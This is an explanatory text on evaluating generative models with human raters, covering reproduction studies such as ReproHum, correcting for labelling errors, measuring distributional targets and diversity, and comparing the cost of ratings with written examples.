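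With 100 texts per method, the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.21. In the 2023 paper, the new method scored 4.03 for matching the intended tone and its nearest rival scored 3.85, a difference of 0.18 that could be due to chance. The paper reports that raters scored 100 texts for each task and that the final results average 300 sets of scores, which suggests 100 texts per method. If the eight methods instead shared the 100 texts, each had only 12 or 13, and the threshold would be 0.59.

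Li and colleagues state that human raters gave their system a significant advantage over every other method in matching attributes, fluency and diversity. The scores in their table favour the system on fluency and diversity, but contradict the claim about matching attributes. For short stories, the system scored 4.74 for matching the target, and a model with ordinary written instructions scored 4.73. For longer stories, it scored 3.65, the same as a model with extra training and below a rival method's 3.77. Users can also request an intensity for each attribute, such as 0.5 for love and 0.2 for formality, but raters gave a single score for how well the text matched the attributes, so the scores can't show whether a story was too loving or not formal enough.

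### The ReproHum project

The most reliable way to find out whether a published rating would hold up is to collect it again. ReproHum is a project in which many laboratories repeat earlier human evaluations of language systems. Belz, Thomson and colleagues describe its initial search for suitable experiments in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023). Only 13% of the papers they considered had low enough barriers to a repeat and enough obtainable information. The other 87% weren't necessarily badly reported, since some experiments would have been too hard to run again. The team then found that all but one of the experiments it had selected had flaws that made an exact repeat of doubtful value. It therefore decided to standardise each experiment before having two laboratories run it.

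A participating laboratory receives the original materials, a common set of instructions and any clarifications the organisers obtained from the original authors. It usually doesn't contact those authors itself. The organisers set a minimum rate of pay, and the laboratory records its procedure on the standard HEDS form.

#### Measuring how close two results are

ReproHum compares individual scores with a statistic called CV*, the coefficient of variation adjusted for small samples:

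CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s / mean

Here n is the number of results and s is their standard deviation, corrected for the small sample. With two results, CV* is almost exactly the gap between them as a percentage of their average, so identical results give a CV* of zero. Scores of 1.48 and 1.58, for example, have a gap of 0.10 and an average of 1.53, so CV* is 6.5%.

CV* depends on where the scale starts. On a scale that began at 0 instead of 1, the same two results would be 0.48 and 0.58, and CV* would be 19%. Readers therefore need to shift one set of ratings before comparing CV* for a scale from 1 to 5 with CV* for a scale from 0 to 4.

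When raters sort items into categories, the laboratories compare the old and new labels with Krippendorff's alpha. They also list the original paper's conclusions and check whether each one still holds. Most of a study's conclusions can hold even if its scores have changed a great deal.

#### Explanations of fact-checks

*ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024) repeated part of a 2020 study of programs that explain why a news claim is true or false. Three doctoral students with experience of fact-checking research ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims by how well they covered the important points. One explanation was written by people, one came from a model trained only to produce explanations, and one came from a model also trained to judge the claim. The original raters had also judged three other criteria, which the repeat left out.

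The table gives the average ranks, where 1 is best. The original raters saw more claims than the new raters did, so Loakman and Lin also recalculated the original results for only the 40 claims the new raters saw.

| Source of the explanation | Original, all claims | Original, same 40 claims | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.48 | 1.47 | 1.58 |
| Model trained on both tasks | 1.68 | 1.69 | 1.83 |
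| Model trained on explanations only | 1.89 | 1.88 | 2.03 |

The order is the same, and CV* for the published averages is between 6.5% and 8.5%. All three sources have worse ranks in the repeat, although the explanations hadn't changed. This is probably because raters could give tied explanations the same rank and the new raters did so less often, not because they were harder to please. Without ties, one explanation could fall in a ranking only if another rose, and the three averages would add up to 6. They add up to 5.04 in the original and 5.44 in the repeat, so the original raters must have declared more ties for the better places.

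The gaps between sources barely changed. The two models were 0.19 apart in the original results for these claims and 0.20 apart in the repeat. All six raters, original and new, rated the model trained on both tasks above the other. One new rater was alone in preferring that model's explanations to the human ones.

Agreement was low in both studies, with an alpha of 0.27 for the original ratings of these claims and 0.35 for the new ones. The old and new average ranks of individual explanations had a correlation of 0.54. Noise within the two panels accounts for nearly all of the shortfall from a perfect correlation. If each alpha is treated as the reliability of a single rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives reliabilities of 0.53 and 0.62 for the two three-person averages. Two such panels would have a correlation of only about 0.57 even if they were measuring the same thing.

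#### Errors in translations

*With a Little Help from the Authors* (Plátek, Lango and Dušek, 2023) repeated an earlier study, with a less reassuring result. The original study tested a program that highlights passages where a machine translation has left something out or added something. Two raters each judged whether the translation was really wrong in about 700 highlighted passages. Plátek and colleagues used the same passages, guidelines and interface, but hired two new German-speaking students as raters.

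Even this well-documented study was hard to run again. The original authors had adapted a free annotation tool, and their version no longer worked with current software. The new team got it running only because the organisers allowed them to contact the authors, who had kept a complete working copy. The new team also found a bug in the script that calculated the results. If a sentence had several highlighted passages, the script kept only the last one, though this affected less than 4% of the data.

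The table shows how often raters confirmed what the program had flagged.

| Raters' verdict | Original | Repeat | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged omission is a real omission | 36.3% | 14.2% | 87% |
| Flagged omission contains some error | 39.4% | 22.1% | 56% |
| Flagged addition is a real addition | 2.3% | 2.0% | 16% |
| Flagged addition contains some error | 7.4% | 6.8% | 9% |

Plátek and colleagues print CV* values of 19.56 and 15.34 for the two kinds of result about omissions. These match the standard deviations before division by the mean. The formula that reproduces their other two values gives much higher figures, 87 and 56. The figure of 16% for additions looks large even though the two results differ by only a third of a percentage point, well within the original margin of error.

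The original paper concluded that the program was better at finding omissions than additions. This held in the repeat, but the advantage shrank from 34 percentage points to 12. The share of flagged omissions that were real fell from more than one in three to one in seven.

Much of the change comes from how the raters treated translations that leave out something trivial the reader can easily infer. Under the guidelines, raters could call such a translation wrong and give the omission as the type of error, or call it correct and give the omission as the likely reason for the program's warning. The original pair of raters chose "wrong" 107 times and "correct" 25 times, while the new pair chose "wrong" 7 times and "correct" 103 times. The two pairs noticed a similar number of trivial omissions, 132 and 110.

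Agreement within each pair did not reveal this. Kappa for the basic verdict was 0.53 in the original and 0.60 in the repeat, so the new raters agreed with each other slightly more than the original raters had, even though they disagreed sharply with the original raters. A developer who wants to know whether scores would stay similar with different raters has to try different raters.

#### Repeating the order and repeating the scores

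In both repeats, the ranking stayed the same but the scores changed, slightly in one case and greatly in the other. Two studies can't establish how often this happens, and both compared things that differed by a fair amount. Rankings can also change when the differences are small or the raters are careless. When Karpinska and colleagues collected crowd ratings of the same human-written stories on another day, the stories' lead over GPT-2's in relevance almost disappeared.

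A shift in scores matters if the hotel has set a target of 4 or compares this month's average with last month's from a different panel, but not if it only wants to know which of two models is more cheerful and the same people rate both. An unchanged model could appear to improve because a new panel draws the line between friendly and delighted in a different place. To detect this, the hotel should mix some of last month's replies into each new batch. If the new raters score those old replies half a point higher than the previous panel did, a half-point rise in the average for new replies isn't evidence that the model has become more cheerful.

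## Rating a set of outputs against a target distribution

Mixing old replies into each new batch keeps a hotel's cheerfulness scores comparable, but each score still describes a single reply. Some targets apply only to a whole set. Suppose the hotel wants an image model to draw receptionists for its website, half of them women and half men. If raters score each picture separately for friendliness and realism, a thousand friendly, realistic pictures of men would each get full marks, and so would the set, even though it includes no women.

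Text models can fail in the same way. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) compared several ways of training GPT-2 to write very positive text, using 10,000 samples per method. One of the trained models wrote "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" all 10,000 times, and an automatic classifier accepted every copy as very positive. With the training method of Ziegler and colleagues, two sentences made up 80% of the samples. Khalifa and colleagues call a requirement on every output pointwise and a requirement on the whole set distributional. They are different because a model can meet any pointwise requirement by repeating one sentence that satisfies it.

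### Labelling outputs and counting the shares

The simplest check is to label and count. Raters give each picture a label, such as woman, man or unclear, and the hotel compares the share of each label with its target. Total variation distance sums up the gap in one number:

total variation distance = ½ × sum over all labels of |observed share − target share|

If raters label 60% of the pictures as women, 35% as men and 5% as unclear, the distance from an even split between women and men is ½ × (10 + 15 + 5) = 15 percentage points. This is the smallest share of pictures that would have to change label for the set to match the target.

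The hotel sees only a sample of what the model can draw, so the shares have a margin of error. For a share p and n independent pictures, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p near 50%, a margin of 5 points requires 385 pictures, and 2.5 points requires 1,537. Chance also inflates the total variation distance, because the distance can't be negative. Samples of 385 pictures from a balanced model will be about 2 points from an even split on average. With ten equally common labels instead of two, the average distance is about 6 points, so a distance of 6 points would not be evidence that the model had missed its target.

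The wording of the prompt also affects the result. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023), crowdworkers labelled about 2,000 faces from the image model Stable Diffusion. The share of women was 18.6% when the prompt asked for the face of "an individual", 22.6% for "one person", 26.2% for "a human being" and 54.8% for "a person". A hotel that tested only the last wording would have thought the model nearly balanced. Pooling prompts can also mislead, because a model that draws every receptionist as a woman and every manager as a man can still average 50%. The hotel should test the prompts it plans to use and count the labels for each one separately.

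### How labelling errors distort the shares

Suppose 20% of 1,000 pictures show women, and raters label 90% of the women and 90% of the men correctly. They label 180 of the 200 women as women, but also 80 of the 800 men, so the observed share is 26%. In general,

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

where sensitivity is the proportion of women whom raters label correctly and specificity is the same proportion for men.

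Labelling more pictures doesn't remove this error, but getting more labels for each picture reduces it if raters make their mistakes independently. A majority of three such raters would be right 97.2% of the time, and the observed share would fall to 21.7%. The earlier advice to rate each output only once was for comparing average scores, so it doesn't settle how many labels to collect per output for a count.

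When raters are equally accurate on both groups, their mistakes pull the observed share towards 50%, so an unbalanced model looks more balanced than it is. Teo and colleagues found a large shift towards 50% with StyleGAN2, a model that generates portraits. Crowdworkers labelled 64.2% of its faces as women. A classifier that was right for 80.1% of women and 91.9% of men put the share at 53.2%. Even a classifier with an average accuracy of about 97% put it at 61.0%.

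Anyone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can undo the distortion. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction by solving the equation above for the true share:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the hotel, this gives (0.26 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.16 / 0.80 = 0.20. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Teo and colleagues used it to correct the two StyleGAN2 estimates to 63.6% and 63.8%. For the more accurate classifier, the correction cut the error from 4.98% to 0.62% of the true share.

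#### When the error rates are uncertain

To estimate the error rates, the hotel needs some pictures with labels it trusts, for example from a panel that discusses each one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected share. They wrote for AI graders, but the arithmetic is the same for people:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

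Here p is the observed share among n pictures, θ is the corrected share, q₁ is the sensitivity, and q₀ is the specificity. The panel's pictures include m₁ women and m₀ men.

With 385 pictures and exactly known error rates, the hotel's corrected share of 20% has a margin of 5.5 points. If the rates come from a panel's labels for 100 pictures, 20 of women and 80 of men, the margin grows to 9.2 points. But if those 100 pictures are a random sample of the model's output, counting the women among them gives a margin of 7.8 points, so the correction would have made the estimate worse. The correction helps when the hotel already knows the error rates well from earlier checks. Lee and colleagues also work out when the correction gives a better estimate than trusted labels alone.

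Less accurate raters make the corrected share much less precise. If they were right only 60% of the time, the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, would be 0.2, and the correction would multiply any error in the observed share by five. With the same 385 pictures and 100 checks, the margin of error would be 54 points. The corrected share can also be negative. For example, with 90% accuracy, an observed share of 8% becomes −2.5%.

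Using old error rates for a new model is also risky. If models A and B both draw 20% women, but raters are 90% accurate on A's photographic style and only 80% on B's cartoons, B's observed share is 32%. Correcting it with A's error rates gives 27.5%, so B seems to draw more women than A. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more serious failure when AI graders marked biology answers from two models. For one grader, sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. Using one set of error rates for both models made the better one appear worse with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring error rates separately for each model before deciding whether to share them.

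### Training towards a target share

Khalifa and colleagues used automatic labels to train a model towards a distribution. They began with a version of GPT-2 trained on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. Women are the subjects of 18.58% of the biographies on English Wikipedia, but only 7.4% of the ones the model wrote. The researchers wanted 50%, with as little other change to the model as possible. The mathematical solution is

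new probability of a text ∝ old probability × e^(λ × φ)

where φ is 1 if the text is about a woman and 0 otherwise, and λ is set so that the share comes out right. Moving from 7.4% to 50% requires e^λ = 0.926 / 0.074 = 12.5, so each biography of a woman becomes 12.5 times as likely relative to the others. Biographies of women keep their old probabilities relative to one another, so the solution doesn't favour a single repeated text.

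This formula describes the ideal model. The researchers trained a real model to approximate it, but that model fell short. The table shows one run with a target for women and another with targets for four groups of professions.

| Subject of the biography | Target | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
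| Business and politics | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |

For women, the distance from the target fell from 42.6 points to 13.3. For professions, science reached only half its target and the four shares after training add up to 74%, although Khalifa and colleagues describe the results as close to the desired shares. If each biography fits at most one profession, and those that fit none count as a separate group, the total variation distance fell from 68 points to 28, a large improvement but still far from the target.

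The researchers labelled these texts with simple rules instead of human raters. They classified a biography as being about a woman or not by the share of female pronouns among all its pronouns, and used word lists to identify professions. These rules are cheap and consistent but crude. The science list contains "student", and the business and politics list contains "officer". One printed sample introduces an "actress, singer, and beauty pageant contestant" and then calls this person "he". A rater could mark that text as unclear, but the rule uses only the pronouns. The researchers could have had people label a few hundred texts to estimate the rule's error rates and correct the measured shares.

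Four further runs combined the two kinds of requirement. In one, every biography was to be about a scientist and half were to be about women. The model reached 74.7% for science and 28.8% for women. But these are separate counts over all the texts, so most of the biographies of women could be in the quarter that wasn't about science. Checking a target for a combination, such as female scientists, requires counting the texts that meet both requirements.

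### Asking raters to judge the whole set

Raters can also judge how varied a set of outputs is. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, showed raters two sets of images side by side and asked which was more diverse. The answer depends on which attribute "diverse" refers to, since one set of apples may vary in colour and another in background.

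The researchers tested several versions of the question on sets whose right answer they had decided in advance. The table shows how often raters gave that answer.

| Question | Sets of four images | Sets of eight images |
|---|---|---|
| Which set is more diverse? | 30.0% | 26.7% |
| Which is more diverse in a named attribute, such as colour? | 82.5% | 53.3% |
| The same, after counting the variants in each set | Not reported | 77.9% |

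Raters did no better than chance when no attribute was named. Naming it was enough for small sets, but for larger sets raters also needed the counting step. Some of the remaining errors may be faults in the answer key. For example, one supposedly diverse set contained chairs of different materials, including metal, iron and aluminium, but raters counted only three or four kinds because many of the chairs looked alike.

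For the main study, Albuquerque and colleagues compared five image models on 86 concept-attribute pairs, such as tree and species. Each model made 20 images per prompt, and the researchers randomly combined these into ten sets of eight. Five raters were to judge each comparison. Including the trials, 20 raters gave 24,591 judgments. With the final form, each judgment took 32 seconds on average. The full design would need 43,000 judgments, so some comparisons probably had fewer raters or were left out.

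Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.8 for every pair of models, which is unusually high for human ratings of generated images or text, though counting kinds of apple is less subjective than judging whether a reply is cheerful. Google's Imagen 3 and Black Forest Labs' Flux 1.1 ranked highest, and neither lost significantly to any other model. To test significance, the researchers first reduced the results for each concept to a single verdict. Ten sets drawn from the same 20 images overlap heavily, so they aren't independent evidence.

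This method measures how many variants appear, not whether they appear in the right proportions. A set of seven women and one man and a set of four of each both contain two genders. Sets of eight are also too small to judge proportions well, since a balanced model would produce a split of six to two, or a more lopsided one, 29% of the time. The hotel could use this method to check that its receptionists vary in age or dress, but to check for an even gender split it still has to label the receptionists' genders and count them.

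### Finding variety that is missing

Sometimes nobody can list in advance which attributes should vary. For example, a hotel may just want a model's replies to be as varied as its staff's. A rater who reads one reply at a time can't notice which kinds of reply the model never writes.

Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, proposed a measure called HUSE for this problem. It starts from a guessing game. A judge sees a text that is equally likely to come from the model or from a reference collection, usually of human writing, and has to say which. If even the best possible judge can only guess, the two distributions are identical. The ideal score is therefore

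2 × lowest possible error rate = 1 − total variation distance

For example, suppose staff reply with jokes and plain thanks equally often, and the model replies only with plain thanks. The best judge attributes every joke to the staff and every plain reply to the model, and is wrong only about the staff's plain replies, which are a quarter of all the texts. The ideal score is 0.5. A human judge who doesn't know that the model never jokes would find both kinds of reply equally believable.

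Hashimoto and colleagues proved that the best judge needs only two numbers for each text: its probability under the model and its probability in the reference collection. The model supplies the first. For the second, the researchers asked 20 crowdworkers how typical each sentence was and averaged the answers. On comments from Reddit, these averages correlated at 0.92 with how common the sentences really were. A simple program then guessed the source of each of 200 sentences, half from people and half from the model, by looking at the 16 sentences with the most similar pairs of numbers. The formulas are

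HUSE = 2 × the program's error rate using both numbers

HUSE-Q = 2 × its error rate using human ratings alone

HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q

HUSE-Q measures quality, and HUSE-D measures diversity. HUSE-D is low when adding the model's probabilities makes it much easier to guess whether a person or the model wrote a text.

The researchers used these scores to study temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely words.

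| Task | Temperature | HUSE-Q | HUSE-D | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing headlines | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Writing headlines | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Casual conversation | 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Casual conversation | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Lowering the temperature greatly improved the human ratings of both systems. But HUSE for headlines fell by half, because the model had become more predictable. It almost never produced phrases such as "shake up front office", which a human journalist had used. The 0.07 drop in HUSE for conversation could easily be chance, since each score has a standard error of roughly 0.05 to 0.07 with 200 sentences.

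HUSE is an upper bound on the ideal score, so a low value shows that a model differs from the reference collection, but a high value doesn't prove that it matches. It also requires access to the model's probabilities and can require 20 or more ratings per sentence. It doesn't identify which attribute is missing, so to find it, the hotel would have to read the staff replies to which the model gave very low probabilities.

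### Realism without variety

*HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar guessing game for images, but with human judges only. Each person sees 50 real and 50 generated images, knows that the split is even, and says which are real. The score is the share of wrong answers, so 50% means people can't tell the difference. Thirty people judged each model, after passing a screening test that required them to identify at least 65% of real and 65% of generated images correctly. An evaluation took about ten minutes per person and cost about $60 per model. A version that flashed images for fractions of a second cost about $360 and ranked the models in the same order.

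Four models scored between 3.8% and 50.7% on small pictures of celebrities' faces. StyleGAN, the predecessor of the model that Teo and colleagues studied, scored highest. People judged 62.2% of its faces to be real, compared with 60.7% of the real faces.

These scores measure realism, and Zhou and colleagues say that diversity is outside the scope of their paper. On larger portraits, StyleGAN scored 27.6% with truncation, a setting that keeps the model close to its typical outputs, and 19.0% without it. Truncation makes the outputs more realistic but less varied, much as a low temperature does for text. Judges might notice the same face appearing 50 times, but a realism score wouldn't show that a model draws mostly women. The hotel would need to report the shares alongside the realism score.

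### Targets with several levels

The hotel may want a dial that makes replies more or less cheerful. The target is then a series of evenly spaced levels. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, tested this with ten settings, from 0 to 9, for five attributes: anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness. Their main measure, Mean-MAE, is the average gap between what each setting should produce and what it does produce:

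Mean-MAE = average over settings of |average score at setting c − target score at setting c|

target score at setting c = lowest target + c/(n − 1) × (highest target − lowest target)

Here n is the number of settings, numbered from 0. (The formula printed in the paper adds up the gaps without dividing by n, but the text describes an average.)

If the hotel's dial has five settings with target scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the replies average 2.0, 2.4, 3.1, 4.2 and 4.4, the gaps are 1.0, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. Their average, the Mean-MAE, is 0.46. A model whose replies scored 3 at every setting would get 1.2. Mean-MAE can hide uneven steps between settings, such as the small difference here between the last two. It also hides variation within a setting, so Zhou and colleagues also report the standard deviation of the scores at each setting. A third measure covers whether the replies still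 answer the question.

For every attribute except conciseness, which the researchers measured by counting words, the scores came from GPT-4 rather than people. GPT-4 compared pairs of sentences, and the Elo system turned its choices into points. For anger, the points ran from about 860 for "Let's work on this issue together" to 2,134 for "I won't tolerate this madness!" The researchers then asked people to judge a sample of pairs. People agreed with GPT-4's order more often when more points separated the two sentences. Their agreement closely followed the Elo prediction, which is 64% for a gap of 100 points.

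If a dial's settings are equally spaced in Elo points, each setting beats the one below it equally often, but raters may not give the settings equally spaced scores on a rating scale. The reverse can also happen. In Diallo and colleagues' steering experiment, disgust ratings rose steeply in the middle of the range of strengths and then levelled off, which shows why spacing needs checking.

### What labels of gender and skin tone measure

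A count of women and men in generated pictures, like the hotel's, is valid only as a count of perceived gender. The people pictured don't exist and have no gender identity, so a label can only record how they look to a rater, who may rely on hair, clothes or make-up.

The correction for labelling errors also depends on human judgment, which Lee and colleagues treat as the truth, assuming that people agree or have a fixed way to settle disputes. For perceived gender, a rater's "error" is a disagreement with the trusted panel, so the corrected share is an estimate of what that panel would have counted. A panel with different ideas about how women look could produce a different figure.

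Forcing every picture into one of two groups adds another distortion. Suppose 40% of the receptionists look like women to nearly everyone, 40% look like men, and 20% are ambiguous. If raters have no "unclear" option and choose "man" when in doubt, the hotel will count 60% men. Teo and colleagues used only two categories and acknowledge that some attributes don't divide cleanly, such as hair that is partly grey. They also warn that the human labels used to train classifiers may be biased.

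Skin tone is a matter of degree, so any set of categories needs arbitrary boundaries. The same face can look lighter or darker depending on the lighting in the picture, the rater's screen and the pictures that came before it. Raters could match each face to a printed or on-screen row of reference colours, and the hotel could measure their consistency by showing some faces again in a different order. People of the same ethnicity vary widely in skin tone, so even a consistent count of skin tones wouldn't show whether the pictures match a target mix of ethnic groups.

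Albuquerque and colleagues suggest that their method could measure demographic diversity without classifying people. The hotel would not have to attach a gender or ethnicity to each picture, but a rater who counts the genders in a set still has to classify the faces mentally. The same doubts about perception apply, and they are harder to investigate because there is no record of how the rater saw each face. If several raters labeled each picture separately, their labels would at least show which faces they disagree about.

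## What ratings cost compared with writing examples

Several labels for each picture cost more than one, and most of the safeguards described so far, such as larger panels, practice rounds and repeated items, also add paid hours. A developer training a model could spend those hours on written examples instead. Written examples can't replace ratings for testing, though, so a developer who chooses them still has to budget for both.

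### The same people writing and comparing

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) offers the best direct comparison. It trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels by splitting each book into about 200 passages, summarising each one, then summarising the summaries. The same trained labelers, paid by the hour, wrote summaries for the model to imitate and chose between pairs of summaries the model had written. Differences in skill or pay therefore can't explain the difference in cost between the two tasks.

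Labelers took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage of a few hundred words, 4 minutes to write a summary of it and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. Including reading time, writing a summary took 6.5 minutes and comparing two took 4, about 40% less.

Wu and colleagues nevertheless describe comparisons as three times as fast, because their labelers usually judged three pairs after reading a passage once. Sharing the reading time lowers the estimate to 2.5/3 + 1.5 = 2.3 minutes per comparison, and labelers actually took 1.8. The three pairs came from only three summaries, so labelers had less to read than with three separate pairs. The comparisons also provided less information, since someone who prefers A to B and B to C will usually prefer A to C. The researchers briefly tried having labelers write several summaries after one reading too, but one person's summaries of the same passage were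 too similar to be worth paying for.

To find out which data improved the model more, the researchers trained a mid-sized GPT-3 on 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 written summaries. They then trained the 5,000- and 10,000-summary models further on about the same number of comparisons. The table shows the human time each dataset would take at 6.5 minutes per summary and 1.8 minutes per comparison.

| Training data | Hours writing | Hours comparing | Total hours |
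|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 written summaries | 1,083 | 0 | 1,083 |
| 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons | 542 | 150 | 692 |
| 20,000 written summaries | 2,167 | 0 | 2,167 |
| 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons | 1,083 | 300 | 1,383 |

The model trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as the one trained on 10,000 written summaries. With 10,000 of each, the model clearly beat the one trained on 20,000 written summaries. In both cases, the mix took 36% less human time to produce than written summaries alone. The saving would have been 19% if every comparison had taken the full 4 minutes.

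These results come from one task and one size of a now-obsolete model. The hours also exclude the computing and engineering needed to train a reward model and then train the summariser against it. A small developer may find these harder to afford than the labellers.

### Why the first examples are worth writing

A written summary teaches a model more than a comparison does, because it shows every word choice rather than the answer to one either-or question. Wu and colleagues estimate that a comparison provides less than one bit of information, while a written summary provides potentially thousands. A model that can barely do the task therefore needs written summaries.

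*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web, using text commands to search, scroll and quote. GPT-3 had never seen these commands, so people had to show it how to browse before it could produce anything worth comparing.

A hotel that wants cheerful replies to complaints could have a milder form of this problem. Suppose a rater takes 30 seconds to judge a reply, and a member of staff takes 5 minutes to write a good one. The time needed to find one good reply among the model's outputs is

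time per good output = judging time / share of outputs that are good

If 2% of the model's replies are good, a rater who spends 30 seconds on each will read 50 on average to find a good one. That takes 25 minutes, while writing one takes five. If half are good, finding one takes a minute. The two methods take the same time when the share of good replies equals judging time divided by writing time, which here is 10%. Training on comparisons also uses the worse replies, so 10% is only a rough point for switching, but comparing becomes more efficient as the model improves because good replies take less time to find.

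Written examples become less useful as they accumulate, because later ones mostly repeat the lessons of earlier ones. A model that imitates people also copies their weaknesses. Nakano and colleagues thought training on written examples alone was unlikely to take a model far beyond human performance. Their best system wrote 64 answers to each question and used a reward model, trained on comparisons, to pick one. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time and to single answers from the model trained only on demonstrations 68% of the time. Some of that gain came from the extra computing needed to write so many answers.

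Meta stopped buying written examples for similar reasons. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company's report on the model, researchers examined 180 examples and found that the model's answers were often as good as those people had written. Because of this informal check, they stopped at 27,540 written examples and put more effort into comparisons, collecting 1,418,091. Annotators still had to write a prompt before choosing between two answers to it.

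For Llama 3, Meta combined rating and writing. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes annotators who picked the better of two answers and then improved it, either by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to change. Editing a decent answer is probably faster than writing one from scratch, and the annotator produces both a comparison and a written example from a single reading. A hotel could do the same by having staff pick the more cheerful reply and then fix anything they wouldn't send.

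### Several raters per comparison

The threefold advantage in Wu and colleagues' study depends on using one labeler per comparison. Three labelers at 1.8 minutes each take 5.4 minutes, not much less than the 6.5 needed to write a summary. At the estimated 2.3 minutes each, they take about 7. If each labeler also reads the passage for only one comparison, the total is 12 minutes, almost twice as long as writing.

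In the dataset of 5,000 summaries and 5,000 comparisons, using three labelers for each comparison instead of one would raise the total from 692 hours to 992, close to the 1,083 hours for 10,000 written summaries. The extra labels might improve the model a little, but OpenAI usually avoided the extra hours by collecting one label per comparison.

Three raters make more sense when individual verdicts matter, such as when a hotel is choosing 100 model replies to use as templates. The hotel should then check whether its staff could write 100 good replies in the time the rating would take.

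### Research questions and expert work

In Nakano and colleagues' project, a demonstration, which meant searching the web and writing an answer with references, took about 15 minutes, and comparing two such answers took about 10. They collected 6,209 demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons, which works out to roughly 1,550 hours of demonstrating and 3,590 of comparing. Comparisons therefore took about 70% of the total time.

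Comparisons took so long because labelers had to read two answers and their references. In the full procedure, they also rated the trustworthiness of sources, marked how well each claim was supported, and compared the answers on several criteria before giving a verdict. For most of the project, labelers had to complete every step for 10% of comparisons and could give just the verdict for the rest. The reward model was trained only on the final verdicts, and attempts to use some of the other information didn't improve it significantly. A developer could save time by leaving out the extra steps, but checking individual claims may make labelers' verdicts more careful, so trying both versions on a small batch first would be sensible.

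*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, with products such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks from their own work, and other professionals compared the models' results with the human ones without being told which was which. For the 220 tasks in the public set, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 to review a model's attempt. At median US wages for the occupations, that came to $361 for doing the task and $86 for the review.

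Three reviews would take 327 minutes and cost $258, which is less than the cost of doing the task once. The 3.7 ratio of working time to reviewing time is approximate, because experts reported their own working times, which colleagues then checked, while software recorded the reviewing times. Another table in the same paper gives an average of 9.5 hours per task for the 220 tasks, which would make the ratio 5.2.

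Reviewing still costs more in total, because each model needs many reviews. Every model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 220 × 9 = 1,980 comparisons. At $86 each, testing one model would cost about $170,000, whereas having experts do all 220 tasks once would cost about $79,000. The $170,000 estimate is probably too high, since experts could rank several attempts together and a task is quicker to review the second time. But Patwardhan and colleagues say a comparison took over an hour on average, and at the same wages, even 1,980 one-hour comparisons would cost about $94,000.

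Their figures also show when reviewing a model's work saves time. If an expert reviews one attempt and redoes the task whenever the attempt isn't good enough, then

expected time = model's time + reviewing time + share of failures × time to do the task

The model takes only a few minutes, so this method saves time when more than 109/404, or 27%, of attempts succeed. Patwardhan and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if the grader preferred it to the human version. GPT-4o succeeded 12.5% of the time, so reviewing its work first was slower than working without it. With o4-mini, which succeeded 29.1% of the time, the work went 1.02 times as fast as without a model, and with GPT-5, at 39.0%, 1.12 times as fast. Newer models succeed more often, which makes reviewing more worthwhile, but the threshold depends on how fast people work.

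### Rates of pay and fixed costs

The amounts in *GDPval* imply wages of about $54 an hour for doing the tasks and $47 for reviewing them. These are estimates from government wage data, not what the experts received, and Patwardhan and colleagues think they understate the market rate for such experienced people. By contrast, Diallo and colleagues paid people about £6.90 an hour (£7.50 for an average of 65 minutes) to rate emotion in texts. Two studies with the same number of rating hours can therefore differ severalfold in cost.

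A developer who buys data from a specialist company also pays for work it can't use. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models with human judgments, describes a contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, as a small one. Buyers throw out more of the early batches because the instructions and the raters still need work. The cost of each usable comparison is

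price per usable comparison = price paid / share kept

NVIDIA and its supplier excluded about half of the annotations for HelpSteer2, so each annotation they kept effectively cost about twice the price per annotation, before any refund.

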